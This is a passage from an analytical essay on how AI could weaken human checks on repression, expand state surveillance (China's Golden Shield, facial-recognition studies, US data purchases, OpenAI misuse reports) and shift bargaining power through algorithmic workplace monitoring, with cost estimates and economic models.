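Intelligence analysts would be the easiest interior ministry staff to replace, since a non-agentic system can do most of their work. Someone still has to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, but a ministry with 500 analysts might keep 20, leaving 480 fewer people who could leak the list.

A censor mostly sorts posts into permitted and forbidden. A model can estimate the chance that a post breaks the rules, and ordinary software can delete every post that scores above 90%. The software acts without anyone approving each deletion, but it doesn't plan or adapt, so it is barely an agent. People still have to write the rules and update them when users invent new code words.

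Non-agentic AI could also replace clerks where the decision is a simple yes or no that a database can carry out, such as whether to renew a permit or pay a pension. A case that involves phoning a hospital or tracking down a missing document needs a person or an AI agent. Automating a clerk's job also removes the risk that a sympathetic clerk will lose a dissident's file on purpose.

A prosecutor could use non-agentic AI to search millions of tax records for offences by opposition politicians, draft the charges and predict which arguments will persuade the judge. A person would normally still have to approve the charges and argue the case in court. But a government that needs ten prosecutors for these cases instead of 100 is more likely to find enough willing ones. When Nixon wanted the Watergate special prosecutor fired in 1973, two officials refused before a third agreed.

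Police officers are harder to replace. A model can give them a suspect's address, when the suspect is likely to be home and the chance that the suspect will resist, but someone still has to make the arrest. A robot that could chase and restrain people would have to be agentic. The ministry can avoid some arrests, though, by choosing punishments that ordinary software can carry out, such as freezing a bank account or cancelling a passport.

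Non-agentic AI can plan a soldier's route, manage supplies and pick out targets in a video. A person still has to decide to fire, unless the army leaves that decision to an AI agent. Better tools may let each soldier control more weapons, so the army could shrink even if a person still decides every shot.

### Are the remaining people enough to stop a ruler?

Suppose each person who takes part in a crackdown has a 1% chance of leaking the plan, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of people. A leak is almost certain with 1,000 people, but the chance falls to 63% with 100 and about 10% with ten.

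In reality people influence one another, and one refusal can set off many more, as it did in the Philippines. The ruler also chooses who takes part. If a model could pick out people who are a tenth as likely to leak, the chance that at least one of 100 people leaks would fall from 63% to about 10%. Nobody has shown that a model can predict loyalty that well, but even a modest improvement in selection would help the ruler.

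The ministry could also hide its plan from the people who carry it out. It could ask a bank to freeze 200 people's accounts, a phone company to disconnect their numbers and the police to question them about unpaid fines. Each request might look routine to the person who handles it, and only the official with the full list would know that all 200 people are organising the same march. Governments could always divide up work this way, but they needed staff to draw up the plan, and those staff knew its purpose. With a good non-agentic planner, the official could draw up the plan alone. The secrecy wouldn't last, because the families would soon talk to each other, and the police would realise what they had taken part in and might refuse the next time.

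Non-agentic AI could also keep soldiers from ever having to choose whether to shoot at protesters. In the cases that Croissant and colleagues studied, the dictator called in the army after the protests had grown too large for the police to contain. The soldiers could see whom they would be shooting at. If AI helps the police arrest the organisers a week earlier, the crowd may never gather.

On the other hand, the people who remain would each have more power over the ruler. If a crackdown depends on 12 technicians instead of 3,000 police officers, a single technician can seriously disrupt it by refusing. Dictators already have good reason to fear insiders. In one dataset that Croissant and colleagues cite, coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, while nonviolent mass protests removed only 7%.

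But insiders who can threaten a ruler won't necessarily use that power to protect the public. The ruler in the earlier example could offer each of the 12 technicians more than $8 million a year. If they turned down the money and overthrew the ruler, they might take power themselves, since four of the six coups in the study replaced one dictator with another.

The need for people to carry out orders is therefore a real but unreliable check on mass violence, since 19 of the 40 armies attacked the protesters. A ruler who makes good use of targeted arrests, frozen accounts and selective prosecutions may never need to order the army to shoot. The need for people is a much weaker check on these methods, because they take fewer people and look more like ordinary work.

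## How does AI change state surveillance, and does it strengthen governments?

AI lets a government use far more of the information it collects, because software can do the reading and listening that people used to do. Studies of China suggest that digital surveillance has helped local governments prevent protests and arrest activists, but those studies cover technology older than language models. People who fear surveillance may also hide the opinions that a ruler most needs to know.

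### From informers to software

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informers when the regime collapsed in 1989, together about one for every 60 residents. It opened letters, listened to phone calls and kept its files on paper. Even at that size, the Stasi could watch only a small part of the population closely.

An AI system could do much of this work in six steps:

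1. Collect calls, messages, camera footage, payments and travel bookings.
2. Transcribe the speech and describe the images in words, so that software can search them.
3. Link each record to a person by matching a phone number, face, bank card or writing style.
4. Summarise everything known about each person in a page or so.
5. Rank people by how likely they are to do whatever the ministry fears.
6. Act on the ranking, for example by questioning the people at the top.

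Non-agentic AI can handle everything from transcription to ranking. Linking records to people matters a great deal, because a recording of an angry phone call is of little use to the ministry until it knows who was speaking. Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* quotes Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, on research in which language models identified who wrote anonymous posts, a task that would take a human investigator hours. Mistakes in linking also carry through to the later steps. If the software attaches a stranger's angry call to a teacher's file, the teacher will rise in the ranking, and an official who reads only the summary won't notice the error.

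China built an early version of such a system with little AI. Its Golden Shield Project, which began operating in 2003, connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip (Xu, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, 2020). This works because a ticket booking is already a structured record that includes an identity number. Newer AI can also process unstructured material, such as phone calls, photographs and letters.

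Governments have plenty of material that nobody reads. In an interview reproduced by New Savanna (2026), Ezra Klein's guest recalled that one intelligence agency would need eight million analysts to process everything it collects in a year, but couldn't remember which agency, so the number is only a rough indication. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, is a better-documented case. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that FinCEN receives about four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them.

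Language models process text in fragments called tokens. If each of those reports is 2,000 tokens long, a year's reports total eight billion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could process all of them for $800.

Informers still have some advantages. They can listen in a kitchen where nobody has a phone, and ask what someone meant by a remark. But they can also lie to get revenge, and Xu notes that a large bureaucracy of human agents may itself threaten the dictator.

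### What would it cost to watch every camera?

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having AI watch the footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens.

A camera that supplies a frame every ten seconds produces 3,153,600 frames a year, or about 3.15 billion tokens, which would cost $315 to process. For 100 million cameras, processing would cost $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to about $30 billion. That is roughly $90 per US resident.

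The number of cameras is plausible. A court filing quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got* put it at about 70 million in 2018, which would bring the cost down to $22 billion. But that count includes cameras in shops and car parks, and Patel's estimate leaves out the cost to the government of obtaining their footage. At 100 kilobytes a frame, the cameras would send about 32 billion gigabytes a year.

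One frame every ten seconds is enough to notice a crowd gathering, but not to follow someone down a street. A person walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in that time and could pass a doorway camera between frames. Taking a frame every second would raise the cost to $315 billion. But simple motion detection could skip frames where nothing has changed, and if that removed nine frames in ten, the cost would be back to about $32 billion.

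A thousand tokens per frame may be enough for the model to describe a street scene but not to recognise a distant face, so the government would probably need separate facial-recognition software. The estimate also covers only the model's input. If the model wrote a 50-token description of each frame, at four times the price per token, the total cost would rise by a fifth.

The $0.10 price is Patel's figure for a fairly good open model. But the cameras would produce ten billion tokens every second, and a buyer on that scale might not get the advertised price. It might pay less by running the model in its own data centres, or more if there weren't enough chips.

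Patel also says that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, but gives no source. The table shows how much the rate matters if everything else stays the same.

| Yearly fall in price | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| Threefold | $31.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
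| Twofold | $31.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $7.9 billion | $2 billion |

The last figure in the top row is not believable as a total, because the costs of networks, storage and electricity won't fall nearly as fast as the price of running a model. But Patel's main conclusion holds even if prices fall much more slowly. If they only halve each year, a rich government could still afford the processing by 2030.

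A government also doesn't need to watch every camera. Watching 100,000 of them, around parliament, the main stations and the universities, would cost about $32 million a year at the 2026 price, which many poorer governments could afford now.

### Most of the people on the list would be innocent

Suppose a country has 250 million adults, and 10,000 of them organise protests. A model flags 99% of the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,900 organisers and 249,990 other people, so about 96% of the people it flags are not organisers.

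This happens because organisers are so rare that even a tiny error rate, applied to almost 250 million people, produces far more false alarms than there are organisers.

If a second model with the same error rates examined everyone on the list, and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, the list would shrink to 9,801 organisers and 250 innocent people. But the two models would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging a journalist who interviews organisers every week.

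Real error rates would probably be worse too. If the model caught half of the organisers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would list 2.5 million innocent people and only 5,000 organisers. The ministry might not realise how bad its model was, because it could count only the organisers it had found.

A list that is 96% wrong may still be useful to a coercive state, although it should be useless as grounds for arrest in a court that requires evidence against each individual. About one in 26 people on the list is an organiser, compared with one in 25,000 adults in the population. If the police spent ten hours on each person listed, about 1,400 officers could investigate everyone on the list in a year.

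The errors might not weaken deterrence much either. Someone deciding whether to organise a protest compares the risk of doing so with the risk of staying at home. In the first example, organisers have a 99% chance of being listed, while everyone else has a 0.1% chance. That difference gives people a strong reason not to organise, even though most of the people listed stayed at home.

The state has more reason to care if the mistakes fall on one group. If half of the false alarms came from an ethnic minority with a million adult members, one in eight of them would be on the list. Staying quiet would protect them much less, and their families would have good reason to hate the government. In surveys of past repression, Xu also reports that indiscriminate repression can bring sanctions, damage the economy, provoke larger protests and split the elite. So accuracy matters to dictators, but they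 can tolerate far more errors than a fair legal system could.

### How US agencies buy personal data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and this protection covers some data they share with companies. Patel's claim that it gives no protection to data shared with a bank, phone company, internet provider or email provider is too sweeping. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone-location records from a phone company. A federal appeals court has also protected the contents of emails.

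Agencies can avoid much of this by buying data instead of demanding it. A weather app might record where a phone goes and pass it to an advertising company. A data broker then combines it with records from other apps and sells the result. The government argues that buying this data is legal because the agency pays for it like any other customer. Civil liberties groups argue that it violates the Fourth Amendment. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a warrant, but the Senate didn't take it up.

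Brokers sell location histories, purchase histories and demographic details, according to Nazzaro. Location data may carry an advertising number instead of a name, but that does little to hide the phone owner's identity. A phone that is at the same house every night and the same school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house. An analyst could always have worked this out for one phone, but software can do it for millions.

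Nazzaro reports that US Customs and Border Protection bought data from the online advertising industry. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, was receiving taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from the Transportation Security Administration. Each agency collected its data for a different purpose. Combined, the data could show where someone lives, what they earn, whether they are ill and when they next plan to fly.

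None of this proves that the US government is using language models to watch its population. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance, Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, rejected the idea that the department wants to do this. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thought it unlikely, given the restrictions in US law. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said the full extent of possible uses wasn't yet known and that people should watch what infrastructure the government builds.

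That concern has a precedent. As Patel recalls, the National Security Agency justified collecting Americans' phone records in bulk by citing a law that allowed it to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The programme ran for years under secret court approval before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that AI helps governments control protest. It combines almost three million Chinese government contracts with news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Police and other public security agencies had signed about 28,000 of the contracts with facial-recognition companies.

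Local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could suggest that it causes protests, which makes it hard to tell whether it works.

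Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether a protest goes ahead but which the police can't control. They used 18 weather variables, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, to estimate when conditions favoured unrest. They then tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

Weather favourable to unrest had less effect where the police had more AI. With an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather came with a rise in unrest of about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the rise was about 0.69, or a quarter smaller. Adding surveillance cameras along with the AI halved the effect of the weather, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

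The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% range from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. But another test supports the finding. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments buying modern technology.

The police also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is evidence for a shift that was mostly hypothetical in the argument about loyal AI. Fewer officers patrolled among the people they might one day have to arrest, although the police still needed some to do so.

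The purchases also helped the suppliers. Companies that won police contracts in places with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49%, and became more likely to export. Demand from Chinese police may therefore improve the tools that other governments can buy.

The study measures how much AI the police bought, not how they used it. It can't distinguish protests that people were too afraid to join from protests whose organisers were already in custody. Police departments also didn't buy AI at random, so those that bought a lot may have been better at control in ways the data don't capture. And protests that go ahead or not depending on the weather are very different from a national uprising. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

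### More arrests, fewer hospital beds

Xu instead studies what governments do once they have better information. Dictators often don't know who their radical opponents are, because people hide their views. They may therefore spend money on things that benefit everybody, such as welfare and farming, to keep moderate critics from joining the radicals. If surveillance can identify the radicals, arresting them may be cheaper than this spending.

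To test this, Xu compared how spending changed in Chinese localities that completed the Golden Shield Project at different times. About 40 prefectures finished the databases and identity scanners by 2005, while some 280 took longer. Counties in the early prefectures went on to spend between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. The range comes from two statistical methods, which give a lower and an upper bound if the assumptions behind one of them hold.

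The next phase added street cameras. Xu compared about 660 pilot counties with the rest of the country, using 4,531 detentions recorded by human rights organisations between 2006 and 2017. Counties with cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, almost doubling the average of 0.13. That is still only about one extra known prisoner per county every ten years, or some 60 a year across all the pilot counties. The true number may be higher, since human rights groups don't hear about every case.

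Spending on the public grew more slowly at the same time. Early Golden Shield counties spent about 29 million yuan more on security than comparable counties, but 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. The camera counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7% less grain than they otherwise would have. There was no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils.

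We would expect this pattern if rulers concede less when repression becomes easier, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The pattern also means surveillance can hurt people who never protest. A farmer with no interest in politics may lose a subsidy because the government no longer needs to keep farmers content.

But by 2017, the camera counties were detaining no more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data can't show which. The findings also concern databases, scanners and cameras much less capable than the AI of 2026.

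### The people who still do the watching

China's surveillance depends on many people. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed about the labour behind domestic spying, argues in *The Sentinel State* that political control in China owes less to facial recognition and GPS tracking than to the Communist Party's human organisation. If so, a government that bought the same software without building a similar organisation might get much less from it.

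The sociologist Han Zhang argues that information alone doesn't prevent protest, because local police and neighbourhood workers have to act on it (Population Studies and Training Center, *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, 2026). In the past, governments could rarely tell whether those workers were patrolling and reporting.

Zhang calls this system a "two-layer panopticon", after a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching. A ministry could watch its own officers as well as the public. If an officer's phone shows that they spent the afternoon at home, they can't claim to have visited 20 households. Such monitoring would make it harder for officers to resist by quietly doing their jobs badly, even if machines didn't replace them.

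Digital technology can also help the opposition by letting people organise faster. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which technology helps both sides and the government can strike before a protest starts. Dragu and Lupu conclude that new technology may still strengthen authoritarian control. The model shows that this outcome is possible, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

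### Does the fear of being watched change what people do?

Surveillance can work without an arrest if people hold back because they think someone is watching. Researchers call this a chilling effect.

Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, compared the two kinds of surveillance in a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both made students less willing to take part in civic life. But digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in other people and to their view of the regime as legitimate, which is an advantage for a ruler. Unlike informers in East Germany, cameras give people no reason to suspect their friends.

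That advantage may depend on people not thinking much about the cameras. *Knowing Is Disturbing* reports a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China in which learning about digital control substantially reduced support for it. The effect was larger for surveillance than for censorship, and largest when people felt personally targeted.

The two findings are compatible, since people can resent surveillance and still be too frightened to protest. But survey respondents in an authoritarian country may also be careful about what they tell a researcher about politics. Neither experiment shows how many people would stay away from a march.

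### How governments used language models in 2025 and 2026

In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined Chinese procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. They found that the government was introducing AI throughout the criminal justice system, from policing to courts and prisons. Officials were encouraging courts to use it to draft paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences.

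The government was also developing models to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and testing some of them. Most commercial models handle these languages too poorly to do this, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets, so the state is paying for the work. The new models could remove an accidental protection for minorities, since a police force with few Uyghur speakers can read only a little of the Uyghur writing it collects.

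Censorship was further along, with AI able to find and delete forbidden posts within seconds. Companies still sought human reviewers for their cultural and political judgement in more than 100 job advertisements, though Ryan and colleagues expect that need to shrink. Their documents are good evidence of what officials and companies planned and bought, but weaker evidence of how well the systems worked.

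OpenAI has published several cases based on accounts it banned. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent surveillance operation that OpenAI called "Peer Review". The users wrote sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media and, according to eWeek, claimed that it had supplied real-time reports about protests.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare travel bookings with police records to warn when people classed as high-risk were on their way. Another user wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan platforms such as X, Facebook and TikTok for political and religious content. In both cases ChatGPT helped with the documents and did none of the monitoring. OpenAI couldn't confirm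 that anyone had used either tool.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told CNN that Chinese officials had been watching their population for a long time and were now thinking "maybe we can use this to get a little bit better". That seems to describe these cases fairly, since the Uyghur proposal has almost the same design as the Golden Shield's alerts about petitioners.

A case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a better idea of the labour involved. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. Most of the work was harassment and propaganda, but it also included profiling targets. In one campaign, operators spread a fake obituary and photographs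 of a gravestone for a dissident who was still alive.

AI had not made those hundreds of people unnecessary. The results were also uneven. Videos from a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi had no more than four views each by late November 2025. OpenAI can observe only the people who use its products, and an agency with a good model of its own has little reason to use an American chatbot. OpenAI's cases therefore show that officials are interested, but they probably don't include the most capable systems.

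### Fear also corrupts the information

A ruler who punishes critics will hear less criticism. Xu acknowledges that preventive repression may stop people from revealing what they really think, which would leave the ruler even less informed in the long run.

Suppose half the population supports the ruler. In a fairly relaxed country, 90% of supporters and 30% of opponents praise the ruler in their messages, so someone who sends praise has a 75% chance of being a supporter (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). Now suppose people learn that software reads every message, and 99% of supporters and 95% of opponents send praise. The chance falls to 51% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95)). The government has more praise to analyse, but can learn almost nothing from it about who supports the ruler.

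A better model won't solve this. An honest predictor such as Scientist AI should correctly answer 51%, but it can't recover opinions that people never expressed. A worse model, trained when people spoke more freely, might still answer 75% and convince the ruler that support was growing.

Actions are harder to fake than words. An opponent can praise the president in every message but still has to travel to meetings, buy paint for banners and talk to other organisers. Leaving a phone at home helps only if enough other people do the same, because otherwise a silent phone may look suspicious. So a government might remain good at finding organisers long after it had lost track of what everybody else thought.

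Beraja and colleagues cite the argument that news of local unrest also helps China's central government find out what local officials are hiding. For example, the central government can learn that a factory has poisoned a town's water when residents march in protest. If facial recognition stops the march, the local official looks successful and the factory stays open. The central government could search private messages for complaints about the pollution, but it would find them only if residents still dared to write them.

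Rulers can limit the damage by making repression less visible. Xu suggests they could publicise a few cases to frighten people and keep the rest of their surveillance secret. But these aims conflict, because repression only deters people who know about it, and those people also learn to be careful. Repression is also harder to keep secret when the list contains 250,000 innocent people, many of whom will tell their families that the police came.

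## What does AI monitoring do to workers' bargaining power?

AI monitoring can weaken workers' bargaining power, which is their ability to get a better deal by threatening to quit, slow down or strike. It can let an employer get the same effort for lower pay and see who is trying to organise a union. Researchers have mostly studied monitoring's effects on output and stress rather than on bargaining power. On average it does little to raise output, so many employers may be gaining control over their staff without getting more work out of them.

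### What the software records and decides

Algorithmic management means using software to do part of a manager's job. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of this software. Some of the software gives workers instructions, such as when to work and on what. Some tracks their location, speed and tiredness, or the content and tone of their calls and emails. It can also set targets, rank workers on a leaderboard, and reward or punish them.

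Employers record different things in different jobs. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that cameras, sensors and GPS are typical in industry and transport, while office employers are more likely to monitor keystrokes, screens, emails and internet use.

AI lets software judge what workers say, which used to require a human listener. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in employees' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

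Hardly any of this monitoring requires an AI agent. A non-agentic model can transcribe a cashier's conversations and score them for politeness, and ordinary software can cancel the shifts of anyone who scores below a set threshold. The software may have no record that the cashier was ill that week, which a human supervisor might have known. GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, warns that such gaps in what the tools measure can lead to poor evaluations, lower pay, discipline or dismissal.

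### How common is algorithmic management?

In the OECD survey, 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one of the 15 tools. The figure was 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. The gap between the United States and Europe is much wider for the more intrusive tools. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, highlights the figures for monitoring conversations, which are in the last column below.

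| Share of firms using tools that | do any of the 15 tasks | instruct workers | monitor workers | evaluate workers | monitor conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% | 6% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% | 8% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A program that allocates shifts counts, even if it contains no AI. A firm is included even if it uses a tool on only a few of its staff.

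Surveys of workers give lower figures. The Joint Research Centre found that employers automatically track the hours of 37% of EU workers and watch 14% through cameras. Software sets the shifts of 24% and assigns the tasks of 21% (40% in Poland). In another European survey, reported in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of workers said a computer program monitored their performance to at least some extent. EPRS (2025), a European Parliament study, puts the EU average for algorithmic management of any kind at 42.3%, with national figures from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. It adds that most of these systems assist human managers instead of replacing their decisions, though they often make the work more intense.

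People who work remotely through online platforms are watched most closely. In a European survey described in WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters of them said their time was constantly tracked, two-thirds said their communications were monitored, and half said their screens were watched.

*The connected workplace* cites estimates from the 1980s that computers already monitored between 20% and 35% of American clerical workers. Those computers could count keystrokes, but they couldn't tell whether a letter was good or a caller was satisfied.

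### Why better monitoring could lower wages

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) introduced the standard economic model of monitoring. An employer can't watch everyone all the time, so it relies on the threat of dismissal. That threat is empty if a dismissed worker can immediately find an equally good job. Employers therefore pay more than it takes to fill the job, so that workers have something to lose.

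Suppose a worker values avoiding hard work at e a year, in money, and the employer detects shirking at a rate of q times a year and fires anyone it catches. If having the job is worth V more than being unemployed, a shirker gains e a year but can expect to lose qV. Working hard is the better choice as long as qV is at least e, so V must be at least e/q.

The value of the job depends on the wage w. A worker who makes an effort is better off than an unemployed person by w − z − e a year, where z is income out of work. That advantage doesn't last for ever, because the worker may lose the job for some other reason (at rate s) and an unemployed person may find one (at rate f). Future income is also worth less than present income, at interest rate r. V is therefore (w − z − e) divided by (r + s + f), and the lowest wage that deters shirking is

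w = z + e + (e/q)(r + s + f).

Suppose z is $10,000 a year, e is $2,000 and r + s + f is 0.5. If q is 0.25, the employer takes four years on average to catch a shirker. The job must then be worth $8,000 more than unemployment, which requires a wage of $16,000. If new software raises q to 2, the employer catches a shirker in six months on average, the job needs to be worth only $1,000 more than unemployment, and the wage falls to $12,500.

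The expected punishment for shirking is $2,000 a year in both cases (0.25 × $8,000 and 2 × $1,000). The software lets the employer get the same discipline for $3,500 less. The worker does the same job, but is now only $500 a year better off than someone without a job, compared with $4,000 before.

Not everybody loses, because cheaper workers lead firms to hire more people, which lowers unemployment. Lower unemployment makes dismissal less frightening and pushes the wage back up a little. If f rose by 0.4, for instance, the wage would be $12,900. Shapiro and Stiglitz also found that competing firms can end up monitoring too much, because each one ignores its effect on the others. In one version of the model, a tax on monitoring would make people better off overall.

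Some evidence suggests that supervision affects pay in this way. *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture slides by Acemoglu (2024), cites a study that found higher wages in fast-food restaurants owned by the chain than in franchises, where supervision is probably closer. Another study found that a car manufacturer had fewer disciplinary dismissals at plants where its wages were further above local pay. Acemoglu cautions that such findings may have other explanations, such as differences between the workers.

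### What the model leaves out

In the model, the employer sets the wage without bargaining. A minimum wage or union contract of $14,000 would stop the wage from falling to $12,500, however good the software was.

In the model, the employer also catches only people who are shirking. Suppose mistakes in the software cause one honest worker in ten to lose their job each year. That adds 0.1 to s, which raises the necessary wage by only $100 when q is 2. The errors harm these workers far more than the employer, just as errors in a police list harm the innocent people on it far more than the police. But a real employer would also have to recruit and train replacements, which the model ignores.

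The workers in the model are identical, so they all get the same wage, but real employers can use data to set each person's pay separately. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* calls this "surveillance pay" and describes Nicole, a Lyft driver who would go home once she had earned $200. Within two months, her daily earnings had dropped by as much as $50. That doesn't prove that Lyft had learned her target, since there may have been more drivers or fewer passengers. But to pay drivers this way, a company would need only a good prediction of how badly each one needs the money, which drivers could once hide. If it normally pays $20 for a trip and predicts that one driver will accept $15, it can offer $15 and keep the difference.

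Finally, the workers in the model don't mind being watched. Real workers do, and some of them quit.

### What happened when employers watched more closely

*Money or Monitoring* (2025) reports a randomised trial among new workers at an electric-car factory in China. The monitors were people, so the trial only indirectly tests monitoring by software. The researchers chose workstations at random and asked the factory's monitors to visit them one extra time each week. Managers' ratings of the workers there rose by 3.1 points, compared with an average of 81.3 at the other stations. But those workers were also 12.5 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm at the end of the year. The researchers estimated that the better work was worth about 13,300 yuan to the firm and that the extra departures cost it about 31,200 yuan.

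In the same study, the firm offered some applicants a signing bonus of 1,600 yuan. It didn't improve their ratings, but they worked longer hours and were 18.7 percentage points more likely to stay. Because many left before the bonus was due, it cost the firm an average of 880 yuan per worker, and it brought in about 1,900 yuan.

Studies of electronic monitoring find little effect on performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and laboratory subjects in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. A correlation of 0.1 is small, explaining only about 1% of the variation between people, but Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate the effects in real workplaces. A second meta-analysis,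 led by Daniel Ravid and covering more than 23,000 people, also found no link with performance, according to Scientific American.

The average hides some successes. *The Invisible Eye?* found that call quality in a call centre was better when assessments were closer together. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) linked monitoring to better performance in a survey of 223 employees in China, but this kind of survey can't rule out that better-run firms simply monitor more.

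How managers explain the monitoring seems to matter a lot. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, ran a randomised trial in an online labour market and found no significant average effect on output. But output fell when managers introduced or removed surveillance without linking the decision to the worker's performance. Scientific American describes an Upwork trial, apparently the same one, in which the best workers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they could switch off the monitoring software and nobody told them why, but not when they learned that this was a reward for good work.

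Some firms would do better to monitor less. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested removing checklists from a company's stores. Trust and commitment improved, and stores benefited where regional managers had predicted they would. The company then abolished a checklist that people found demeaning and kept one that helped coordinate production.

None of this refutes Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, in which workers make the same effort before and after the new software arrives, and the employer gains by paying them less. These experiments measured changes in effort, not in market wages. A better test would compare wages over several years at firms that adopted monitoring and at similar firms that didn't.

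### The employers' case

Safety is the strongest reason for monitoring. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that read brainwaves. But in a 2020 study cited in the same article, truck drivers under electronic monitoring were more likely to crash, even though they were less likely to exceed their legal hours.

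The purpose of monitoring may explain some of the difference. In the survey behind the LPE Project's *Your Boss Is Probably Spying on You*, American workers reported more injuries and more rushing where employers used monitoring to discipline people or to stop them from raising problems, but not where employers used it for safety or to improve performance. Harsh employers may have more dangerous workplaces anyway, so the monitoring may not be the cause.

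Employers also argue that software is fairer than a supervisor with favourites, but managers who use it are divided. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Across all six countries, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, but 28% worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one.

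Siegel and colleagues list preventing theft among employers' reasons for monitoring. A till that records who opened it can help catch a thief or clear a cashier whose manager wrongly suspects them. But Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis found slightly more misconduct among monitored workers (a correlation of 0.09). Monitoring may make workers resentful, or employers may install more cameras where they already have a problem. The misconduct measured also includes behaviour such as slacking and humiliating colleagues, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether monitoring catches fraud.

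### Finding and discouraging union organisers

Workers who are easy to replace one by one can still bargain through a union, so an employer may gain more by stopping them from organising than from any improvement in their work.

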